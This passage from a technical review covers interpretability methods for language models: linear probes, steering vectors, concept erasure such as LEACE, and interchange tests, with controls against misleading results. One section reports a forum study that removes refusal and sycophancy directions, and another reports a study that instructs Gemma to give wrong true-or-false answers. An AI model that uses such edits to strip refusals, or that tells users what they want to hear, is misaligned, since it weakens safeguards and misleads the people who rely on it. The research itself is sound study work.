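In the main sentiment experiment, Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions at the end of a 120-word passage but applied them at the end of a much shorter prompt. A direction could steer poorly just because it was estimated on a different kind of text. They therefore repeated the experiment so that the sentiment probe used activations from the steering prompt itself, and they used the same question-and-answer template to estimate and apply the truthfulness direction.

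The table gives steering effects relative to the mean difference. The "best intermediate" direction is the one that steered best on half of the held-out data, and the table gives its effect on the other half.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best intermediate, original | Best intermediate, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
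| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

Matching the texts removed the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Gemma and roughly halved it in Qwen. It also made the sentiment direction at τ much weaker for steering. But the gap in that column is larger than the gap for the best probe, because with matched texts the best sentiment probe moved toward the mean difference, as far as 32τ in Llama. The steering peak still lay closer to the mean difference than the detection peak did in all six cases.

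Gemma's truthfulness result is the opposite, with the direction at τ steering 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. The mean difference's effect on the margin had fallen from 0.56 to 0.19 nats once the researchers dropped the instruction that had preceded the questions. So the claim that steering peaks beyond the best probe is well supported in these models, but the more popular claim that the mean difference steers more strongly than a good probe has an exception even within this study. The control is also imperfect, because it shortened the sentiment texts as well as matching them.

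### Does the mean difference win only because of its variance?

The covariance correction turns a probe away from directions in which the activations vary a lot. The mean difference has no such correction, so it might steer well just because it pushes along high-variance directions, whatever they represent.

The simplest form of this objection applies to interchange, where high variance does mean a larger edit, but not to steering, where the researcher chooses the size of the edit. The formula for the effect of steering at equal K does not include the variance of the activations. The probes at τ even received the larger edits.

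A stronger version of the objection is that later layers may respond more to high-variance directions, so that pushing along them moves every output, including the answer margin. The models do seem more sensitive along the mean difference, since the budget allowed longer pushes along the probe directions. But this general sensitivity also shows up on neutral text, so the budget shortens the push to compensate.

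Gemma provides more direct evidence that variance is not what makes a direction steer. Its mean difference barely detects the concepts, with an AUC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, because a large part of it lies along directions in which activations vary widely within each class. The correction at 10τ shrinks that part, which should weaken the steering if variance caused it. In the original experiment, the corrected direction steered 1.07 times as strongly as the mean difference for truthfulness and 1.27 times as strongly for sentiment.

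Sampling noise may also contribute to the probe's weakness, since it adds spurious weight in low-variance directions. It can't fully explain the weakness, because noise would also hurt detection on held-out texts, which was best at τ.

The objection is not fully ruled out, because directions that disrupt neutral sentences equally may not disrupt answers to TruthfulQA questions equally. A better control would steer along directions that are unrelated to the concept but have as much variance as the mean difference. If steering along those directions at the same K did not change the answer margin, variance could not be the explanation.

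### Restricting probes to directions that affect the output

If accurate probes steer badly because they use directions that later layers ignore, removing those directions should help. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this in four language models with 50 concepts, from expressions of trust to geographic locations. They measure a concept by the total probability P of the words that express it. Let r be a list with a 1 for each such word and a 0 for every other word, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into changes in the words' scores. A small push v then changes P by approximately

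σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv),

where each word counts in proportion to its current probability. The three factors have different meanings:

- Capacity, σ(Jv), is how strongly the push changes the relative scores of any words at all.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It is small when the concept's words are nearly impossible in the context, and also when they are already nearly certain.
- Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is whether the push raises the scores of the right words.

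In steering experiments with mean differences on ordinary web text, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. Capacity was also concentrated, with the models mainly sensitive in a given context to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probes.

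To build what they call a causal probe, Shafran and Geva average the sensitivity matrix JᵀFJ over many texts and token positions, where F describes how word probabilities respond to word scores. They keep the 128 directions with the most capacity and train an ordinary probe restricted to the space those directions span. They then steer text generation with each kind of probe at its best strength, and a language model grades the text for fluency and how well it expresses the concept.

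| Model | Median improvement in steering score over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

The median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. This fits Emneby and colleagues' finding that accurate probes can put much of their weight on directions the network doesn't use. However, a large percentage gain may partly reflect a poor starting point, and the restricted probes often only matched the mean difference, which takes two averages to compute.

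Low capacity hurts steering even when each probe is used at its best strength. This is a little surprising, since a stronger push could make up for a weak direction. One possible reason is that the part of the push that the model doesn't use does harm at high strength. Transformers rescale activations between layers, so a large component that carries no usable information shrinks everything else.

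Shafran and Geva also computed the best direction for each context separately, using a regularised version of G⁻¹b with that context's own gradient and sensitivity. For the same concept in different contexts, these directions had a cosine below 0.2 in most models, and a direction from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. The cosines may overstate the variation because the calculation inverts a nearly singular matrix, but the loss of alignment is stronger evidence. A single-index model with one fixed u may therefore hold only within a narrow set of prompts. If so, a probe fitted to many contexts at once has no single read direction to recover.

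### Predicting when steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which requires no training. This method applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation and checks whether the correct next word gets the highest score. Across 24 two-answer concepts in five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering along the mean difference. For example, the lens was 70% accurate for continents, and steering raised the target word's probability by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. Concepts involving odd and even numbers typically scored near zero on both measures.

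Ordinary probes did not help in choosing which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. This isn't evidence against the probe's direction in particular, because the steering used mean-difference directions.

Concepts that score zero on both measures inflate the headline correlations. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Lens accuracy also didn't predict every steering failure. The lens read a gender concept correctly half the time, but steering barely raised the probability of "she", which was already about 0.4. Every task also had a one-word answer, which suits a method based on single words.

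Billa describes concepts that the lens misses at early layers as nonlinearly encoded. But the accurate linear probes suggest that these concepts are linearly available, along directions that the output layer doesn't use. Later layers can convert these directions into ones it does use, so alignment with the output layer can't be strictly necessary for steering. Billa himself steered refusals successfully at a middle layer. Shafran and Geva's alignment factor accounts for this conversion by using the Jacobian of all the remaining layers.

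A steering vector that works on average often has no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looks for properties of the activations that predict how reliable steering will be. He tested mean-difference vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. He concludes that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

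Gemma's mean difference steers the model despite separating the examples poorly, so good separation isn't necessary for steering. This is compatible with Braun's finding, because Braun compares many behaviours in one model, where poor separation may usually mean that the examples have no consistent difference. In Gemma, the difference seems to be consistent but obscured by a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering.

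### Different vectors with the same effect

Successful steering along v doesn't show that v is the model's representation of the concept, because many other vectors could have worked just as well. In the original review example, the later layers read sentiment as u·h with u = (1, −1). Adding (1, 0), (0, −1) or (3, 2) to h raises u·h by exactly 1, so we can't tell these vectors apart from the model's answer.

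Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. A push of strength α along v changes the word scores by approximately αJv. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v, and so does v plus any multiple of v₀. They state three assumptions:

1. The network is differentiable almost everywhere, so that J exists.
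2. The prompts vary enough for different values of the trait to produce distinguishable activations.
3. J is not zero, so steering can have some effect.

The proof also requires the linear approximation to hold. J must have a lower rank than the number of dimensions, or no nonzero v₀ exists. Because J changes with the prompt, v and v + v₀ are equivalent on all prompts only if the same v₀ satisfies J(x)v₀ = 0 for every prompt x. Shafran and Geva's results make approximate solutions plausible for any one context, but they find that the sensitive directions change between contexts, which makes a v₀ that works for every prompt less likely.

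Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of usable directions from the covariance of the activations over 200 prompts. This measures how the activations vary, not how the output responds, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified a link between the two. Using 200 prompts also limited the estimated rank to at most 200, regardless of the model.

The paper's main experiment added random vectors perpendicular to v, and classifiers for politeness, formality and three other traits gave nearly the same scores. But in a separate test of the model's word scores, a perpendicular vector as long as v shifted them 85% to 105% as much as v itself did in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper emphasises that adding such a vector to v changes the word scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. This is expected from geometry alone, because the replacement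 moves the activation about √2 times as far. That would give a ratio of about 0.71 between the two changes in scores, and the ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

They also compared the mean difference with the direction of greatest variance. The trait scores were similar even where the two vectors were 123° apart. Both vectors may steer equally well, or neither may change the scores much. Braun's thesis has better evidence that different vectors can steer the same behaviour about equally well. He extracted steering vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt and got clearly different directions with similar performance.

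So the experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem, namely that many vectors change a given trait by about the same amount but differ in their other effects. Even if only this weaker claim is true, successful steering with a vector doesn't show that the vector is the only direction for a concept.

Steering experiments can identify the read direction u in a single-index model, but this takes more than one steering vector. Success with one vector v shows only that u·v isn't zero. Pushing along each entry of the activation separately gives the whole gradient, which is parallel to u in such a model.

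### What a successful push shows

Successful steering shows that pushing activations along the direction is enough to change the behaviour. Removal tests are needed to check whether the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

The bad sentiment model, which reads only emphasis, makes the difference concrete. Suppose that positive reviews tend to be more emphatic, with a correlation of 0.5. Half the mean difference between positive and negative reviews is then

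(1, 0) + 0.5(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5).

Adding this vector raises the emphasis reading by 0.5 and makes the model more likely to answer "positive". A researcher would see a sentiment vector steering sentiment judgements in the right direction, even though the model never uses sentiment.

A push can also create states that no prompt would produce. In the Llama-2-7B experiment on birth years, a push with a length of one standard deviation along the DAS direction would, if made along the least squares direction, be about 20 standard deviations. If a push that large changed the answer, we would learn little about how the model handles ordinary inputs.

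Transfer between models is a stricter test of whether a vector captures something general. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit the linear maps that carry directions between their models. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUC, while carried mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own. The AUC and steering percentages measure different things, and some of the steering loss may come from the maps. Gemma's mean difference is again the clearest case. It steered Llama and Qwen 62% to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences when carried as a displacement, but had almost no effect when carried as a scoring rule.

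Random directions are a useful control because steering in almost any direction changes some behaviours. Sadeghi and Becker steered the same three models toward admitting ignorance on trivia questions, and compared directions at the same level of side effects. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model rarely repeated it when asked again, and confident if it usually did. The table gives the increase in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points.

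| Model | Mean difference, uncertain errors | Mean difference, confident errors | Random direction, uncertain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The mean difference clearly has an effect here that a random direction doesn't. The evidence is weaker that steering helps models correct wrong answers. On questions that a model had answered wrongly but could sometimes get right, steering toward "unknown" corrected 11% of the answers in Llama and 3% each in Qwen and Gemma, while a random direction corrected 6% in Llama, 6% in Qwen and 9% in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker therefore attribute the corrections to small pushes on answers that were nearly tied, rather than to the model retrieving facts it had failed to use.

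## Removal and exchange experiments: does the model use the direction?

Removal and exchange (interchange) tests are meant to check whether the model relies on a direction in normal operation, which steering can't show. Both can mislead, in different ways.

### Running a removal test

Take the review model and a direction w of length one.

1. Run the model on a set of reviews and record its answers.
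2. Compute m, the average of w·h over those reviews.
3. Run the model again with h replaced by h − (w·h − m)w, so that every review has the same value along w.
4. Count the answers that change.
5. Repeat with random directions, matched for size.

Many studies set the component along w to zero instead of to its average. If w·h ranges from 48 to 52, zeroing it shifts every activation by about 50, and the model may fail because of that shift rather than the lost information.

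The size of the edit matters in step 5. In the birth-year experiment on Llama-2-7B, the average variance along a random direction is hundreds of times the variance along the least squares probe, so deleting a random direction would disturb the model far more than deleting the probe. A fairer control moves each activation along a random direction by the same distance that deleting the probe moves it, w·h − m. Another option is to match the two edits by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text.

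A positive result shows that w overlaps with the read direction u, and the overlap can be small. Suppose the model's yes-or-no answer is the sign of u·h, the activations are Gaussian with identity covariance, and half the answers are "positive". Deleting a direction at an angle θ to u then changes a share of answers equal to

(90° − θ) / 180°.

Deleting u itself changes 50% of the model's answers, but deleting a direction 60° away still changes 17%. The effect also depends on how balanced the answers are. If the model answers "positive" to 90% of reviews, deleting u completely may change only the other 10%.

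### From amnesic probing to closed-form erasure

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced removal experiments to probing research. It erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations and measured the effect on word prediction. It found that a property can be easy to decode without mattering for the prediction. To erase a property, it used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a linear classifier, removes the classifier's direction, and repeats on what remains until no linear classifier can predict the property.

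INLP usually needs many rounds because a classifier's direction is a filter, and deleting it leaves much of the concept behind. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE's approach to this problem as an adversarial game, in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the concept while an edit of limited rank is optimised to prevent it.

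*LEACE* (2023) replaces the game with a formula. It looks for the smallest edit that leaves zero covariance between the activations and the label. For a yes-or-no label, zero covariance means that the two classes have the same average activation. No linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss can then beat one that ignores the activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that, for such a label, it removes at most one direction from the whitened activations. In this report's notation it becomes

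h′ = h − c · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·c), with w = Σ⁻¹c,

where μ is the average activation. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the least squares probe w and subtracts it along the covariance direction c. A plain projection uses the same vector for both jobs. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods coincide when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance, in which case w and c are parallel.

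The earlier example, h = z(1, 0) + t(0.6, 0.8) with z and t uncorrelated, shows the difference. For each edit, the table gives the values later layers would read as z and t, and how well a newly fitted linear probe could still predict z.

| Edit | Reading of z | Reading of t | New probe's correlation with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe, (1, −0.75) | 0 | t + 0.6z | 0.51 |
| Project out the mean difference, (1, 0) | −0.6t | t | 0 |
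| LEACE | 0 | t | 0 |

Projecting out the mean difference leaves less for a new probe to find than projecting out the original probe's direction does. But a layer that reads z then receives −0.6t instead, which may make its output erratic, whereas projecting out the probe's direction sets that layer's reading to zero. Only LEACE removes the reading of z without putting anything in its place or altering t. A test of whether information remains may therefore give the opposite result from a test of whether the model can still read it.

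LEACE leaves nonlinear information intact, such as the country feature in BlueDot's puzzle network. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that some linear score may still rank members of one class above members of the other better than chance, because classes with equal averages can have different distributions.

### When behaviour survives

The forum post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* describes a removal test that seemed to fail. Its author trained a linear classifier on activations from the middle of a 48-layer GPT-2 to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, then projected out the classifier's direction. A new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's output barely changed. The author reports in the discussion that the model's preference for the matching pronoun fell from 0.87 to 0.82, on a measure with a maximum of 1.

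Much of the apparent redundancy in how GPT-2 stores gender came from deleting a filter, the direction a classifier uses to predict gender. With INLP, the author had to remove more than five directions before the model's use of gender suffered, which seemed to support the idea that GPT-2 stores gender in so many directions that losing one hardly matters. But RLACE found a single direction whose removal cut a new classifier's accuracy to about 50% and lowered the pronoun measure to 0.73. This direction had a cosine of only 0.6 with the original classifier's direction. INLP and RLACE share a first author, who replied that the result had surprised his team too. He explained that, for classification, the direction that best predicts a concept is not the one whose removal most impairs prediction.

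Even after RLACE, most of the pronoun preference remained. The model may have used nonlinear information, or the deleted direction may not have generalised beyond the sentences used to find it. The experiment was informal, and the author initially swapped the titles of two plots, which reversed part of the interpretation until the post was corrected.

Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, ran broader tests on gender in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. He fitted directions on simple sentences like "She took her", then tested them by exchange on harder English sentences and on French ones. Ordinary probes failed, while RLACE generalised to some extent. A direction trained on exchanges, similarly to DAS, did slightly better than RLACE and had a larger effect when removed. He later became less enthusiastic. On automatically altered web text, the trained direction worked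 much worse, whereas projecting out the mean difference and LEACE still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

When there is real redundancy, deleting a direction can leave the answers unchanged even if the model reads exactly that direction. Suppose the model reads sentiment from the last token and from the word "delicious", adds the two readings and answers with the sign of the sum. Deleting u at the last token leaves the other reading, which has the same sign, so no answer changes. Later layers may also contain backup components that become active only when the usual signal disappears. Deleting the direction at every token and in every later layer detects some of these cases, but it disturbs the model much more.

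### When behaviour changes for another reason

Removing a direction can also change behaviour by damaging unrelated abilities. In a repeat of the GPT-2 experiment on a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, RLACE found a direction with extremely large values. Removing it harmed the model's abilities on every topic, so a drop in correct pronouns would have been poor evidence about gender.

The damage can be harder to notice when the concept is correlated with something else. Take the bad sentiment model again, which reads only the emphasis t, with a correlation of 0.5 between sentiment and emphasis. The covariance direction is then (1.5, 0.5), and LEACE leaves

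h′ = (t − 0.5s)(1, 1).

The model now reads t − 0.5s where it used to read t, so erasing sentiment changes its answers even though it never used sentiment. Erasing a random direction as a control would not reveal the mistake, because a random direction is not correlated with t. Balancing the reviews so that sentiment and t are uncorrelated would prevent it. Alternatively, SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen label, but the researcher has to know which label to protect.

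### Removal studies from 2026

An independent researcher has proposed testing detection, steering and removal separately. The results are self-reported in a forum post and have not been peer reviewed. They cover refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in models including Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B, with directions from mean differences and from logistic regression. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour with an AUC of at least 0.91, and all of them reportedly steered it. Removal separated them:

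- For refusal in Llama-3, removing either direction reduced the behaviour.
- For sycophancy in Llama-3, the mean difference worked and the logistic direction had no effect.
- For refusal in Gemma-2, the logistic direction worked, while removing the mean difference raised refusals by 3 percentage points.

The researcher blames a large component of Gemma's mean difference that has little to do with refusal. When the researcher corrected for the direction of greatest variance within the classes, removing the mean difference lowered refusals by 17 points. This resembles what Sadeghi and Becker found in a later Gemma model. But the researcher also claims that removing the uncorrected direction leaves the refusal signal largely intact, which can't be quite right. Projecting out the exact mean difference makes the class averages equal, so no linear reading can separate the classes on average. More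 plausibly, unrelated variation obscures the reading, and the model keeps refusing, but less selectively.

The resulting protocol compares the mean difference with its corrected version, keeps the original if their cosine is at least 0.80, and then requires removal to change the behaviour in the expected direction. It classified all 22 cases correctly, 17 with a usable direction and 5 without. The researcher set the threshold on those same cases, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the protocol will work on new ones.

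In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. Projecting out an established truth direction at layer 20 changed 18.1% of its answers, so the probe passed the removal test. To find which features accounted for this effect, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into 16,384 features, then ranked these by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the answer was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

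| 16 features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Answer most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The size of the edits doesn't explain the differences. The features most aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9% of the activation's length, and the features high on both rankings accounted for 5.7%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits didn't break it. If feature i has activity fᵢ and write direction dᵢ, removing it changes the probe's score by −fᵢ(w·dᵢ) and the model's output by approximately −fᵢ(∇F·dᵢ). Ranking features by their alignment with the probe ignores both their activity and the gradient, so a feature that is almost never active can rank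 first even though removing it would rarely change the output.

The experiment shows less clearly what the features do. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of a causal effect. But 710 of the 800 original answers were "True", so a uniform push toward "False" would produce the same pattern even if the features did not help the model distinguish true statements from false ones. The study also covers only one layer of one model. It left out a logistic regression probe because the features with the largest weights depended heavily on the penalty. The top 30 features with no penalty and the top 30 with a strong one had an overlap of 7% of their union, though training accuracy stayed above 98%.

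The circuit study *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces computations further back. It uses transcoders, which replace a network's feed-forward blocks with sparse features so that researchers can follow each feature's influence on a chosen target. Palit and colleagues made one graph of influence on the usual target, the score of the next word, and another of influence on a probe's score. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs.

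| Model and concept | Probe score, before → after removing probe-only features | Next words changed by that removal | Next words changed by removing output-only features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 → 41.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 → 29.8 | 25% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 → −0.10 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0% | 100% |

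Removing the output-only features left the probe scores almost unchanged. For toxicity, this is good evidence that the probe and the next-word prediction rely on different features. We cannot learn anything about the probe-only features from the last row, because removing them did not affect even the probe.

Some of the separation also comes from the experiment's design, because each set contains features chosen for influencing one target and excludes those that influence both. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared features, between 17% and 78% of next words changed. The next word may also have little to do with the concept. After a report that quotes a toxic message, a model might continue with "removed" whether or not it uses the concept of toxicity elsewhere in its reply. The result is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour over a whole answer than about the next word.

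In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) combined removal with exchange. They gave language models questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, probes were at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the premises support, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

Ding and Zhang ran the removal test on Qwen2.5-7B with 30 pairs of ordinary questions that differed in which event was the cause. They found the direction along which the paired activations differed most and projected it out at layer 27. This reduced the divergence between the model's next-word predictions for the two questions by 96.3%. Removing a direction fitted in the same way to nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction hardly changed it. They conclude that the model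 uses the first direction to compare the questions.

I think this shows less than it seems to. The researchers chose the direction along which the paired activations differed most, so removing it should make the predictions more alike, whatever the difference represents. LEACE, which targets the answer label, reduced the divergence by only 21.6%. If LEACE was well fitted, most of the divergence came from differences between the questions other than the answer label.

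The exchange results were weaker. Changing the value along the direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, which Ding and Zhang consider undetectable at their sample size. Copying the whole activation from a matched common-sense question corrected 57.1% of 42 wrong answers. But Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, and copying the whole activation so close to the output largely copies the other question's answer.

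### How an exchange can activate a dormant pathway

Exchange can create a state that no input produces, because it combines part of one activation with the rest of another. This can happen even though exchange only inserts values that the model produced itself, which makes it seem safer than removal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) shows how such a state can make an irrelevant direction look causal.

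Let an activation have two entries. The first is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but the later layers ignore it. They read only the second, which is 0 on every review. The first entry is thus causally disconnected and the second dormant, and copying either of them, or the whole activation, from one review to another changes nothing. Now exchange along the mixture w = (1, 1)/√2, with a negative review as the base and a positive one as the source. The readings are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the edit adds √2·w:

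(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The dormant entry is now 1, so the output changes as if the review were positive. The correlation with sentiment came from the disconnected entry, while the influence on the output came from the dormant one. Removing w doesn't expose the problem either. Projecting it out turns the two activations into (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the output, though in the wrong direction. Since w also detects sentiment and steers the answer, it passes all four tests.

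Feed-forward blocks are especially prone to this, because the matrix that carries their hidden activations back to the residual stream ignores a large set of directions. Makelov and his co-authors used DAS to find such a direction in a task where the model must decide which of two people receives an object. The direction appeared to encode the position of the names, but it was in a block that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. They found a similar effect in factual recall. In the residual stream, by contrast, DAS found a direction for name position that passed further tests, and they argue that exchanges there are less prone to the illusion.

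Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and his co-authors trained and evaluated their directions.

The definition can be too broad, as a small example shows. Let the two entries be x and −x, and let the later layers add them. The first entry holds x and the later layers read it, but the second entry cancels its effect. The activations vary with x only along (1, −1), which doesn't affect the sum. The sum depends only on the component along (1, 1), which is always zero. The first entry's direction is an equal mixture of these two directions, so it meets the definition of an illusion. Makelov and his co-authors acknowledge this equivalent description,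 but answer that exactly cancelling pairs are unlikely to exist in every feed-forward block where they predict such a direction.

Both sides can agree on the measurements, and the label matters little for determining what drives the output on ordinary inputs. Copying the whole activation has no effect under either description, so the variable does not influence the answer through that site.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of exchanging orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of exchanging all of it. In the dormant example, exchanging w moves the reading by +1, the perpendicular direction by −1, and the whole activation by 0. Exchanging a learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than exchanging the whole activation only if exchanging the rest has an opposite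 effect.

If exchanging a direction changes the answer more than exchanging the whole activation, that is a warning sign. DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss tends to find such directions, because the loss keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. Exchanging a learned direction for film-review sentiment just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

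Several precautions follow:

- Exchange the whole activation at the same site, and treat any larger effect of a single direction as a product of the edit.
- If a linear map comes next, delete the part of the direction that the map ignores and repeat the exchange. In the dormant example this leaves only the second entry, and the effect vanishes.
- Compare the edited activations with natural ones, to see whether any reading has left its usual range.
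- Test on new kinds of input and on unrelated concepts, as Fabien did.

These controls also make a negative result easier to interpret. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied five models that name the emotion in a voice. Linear probes on the final state averaged 75% accuracy, while the models' own answers averaged 47%. At an intermediate layer, they selected four directions that carried information about emotion but lay outside those the output layer uses to score the answer words. They exchanged these directions between recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. Compared with exchanging four random directions, this usually had little effect on the answer. They also exchanged the full state to confirm that a change at that layer could affect the answer.

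### Reading the four results together

The conclusions in the table hold only if the researcher has matched the random controls for size and confirmed that exchanging the whole activation works at the chosen site. Without that confirmation, the pattern in the first row could equally come from a dormant pathway. "Decodes" means that a linear probe recovers the concept. Each conclusion applies only to the layer, token positions and kinds of input tested.

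| Decodes | Steers | Removal matters | Exchange works | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses information along this direction, which overlaps with the read direction but need not equal it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The model responds to this information, but another copy or route can probably replace it. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The direction carries only part of what the model uses, or removal damaged something else. |
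| Yes | Yes | No | No | A push can change the behaviour, but nothing shows that the model normally uses the direction. |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The direction matters for the output in some way, but the concept has not been shown to act through it. |
| Yes | No | No | No | The information is present, with no sign that the model uses it along this direction. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model may encode the concept nonlinearly along the direction, as with the country feature. |
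| No | No | Yes | No | Removal probably caused collateral damage. |
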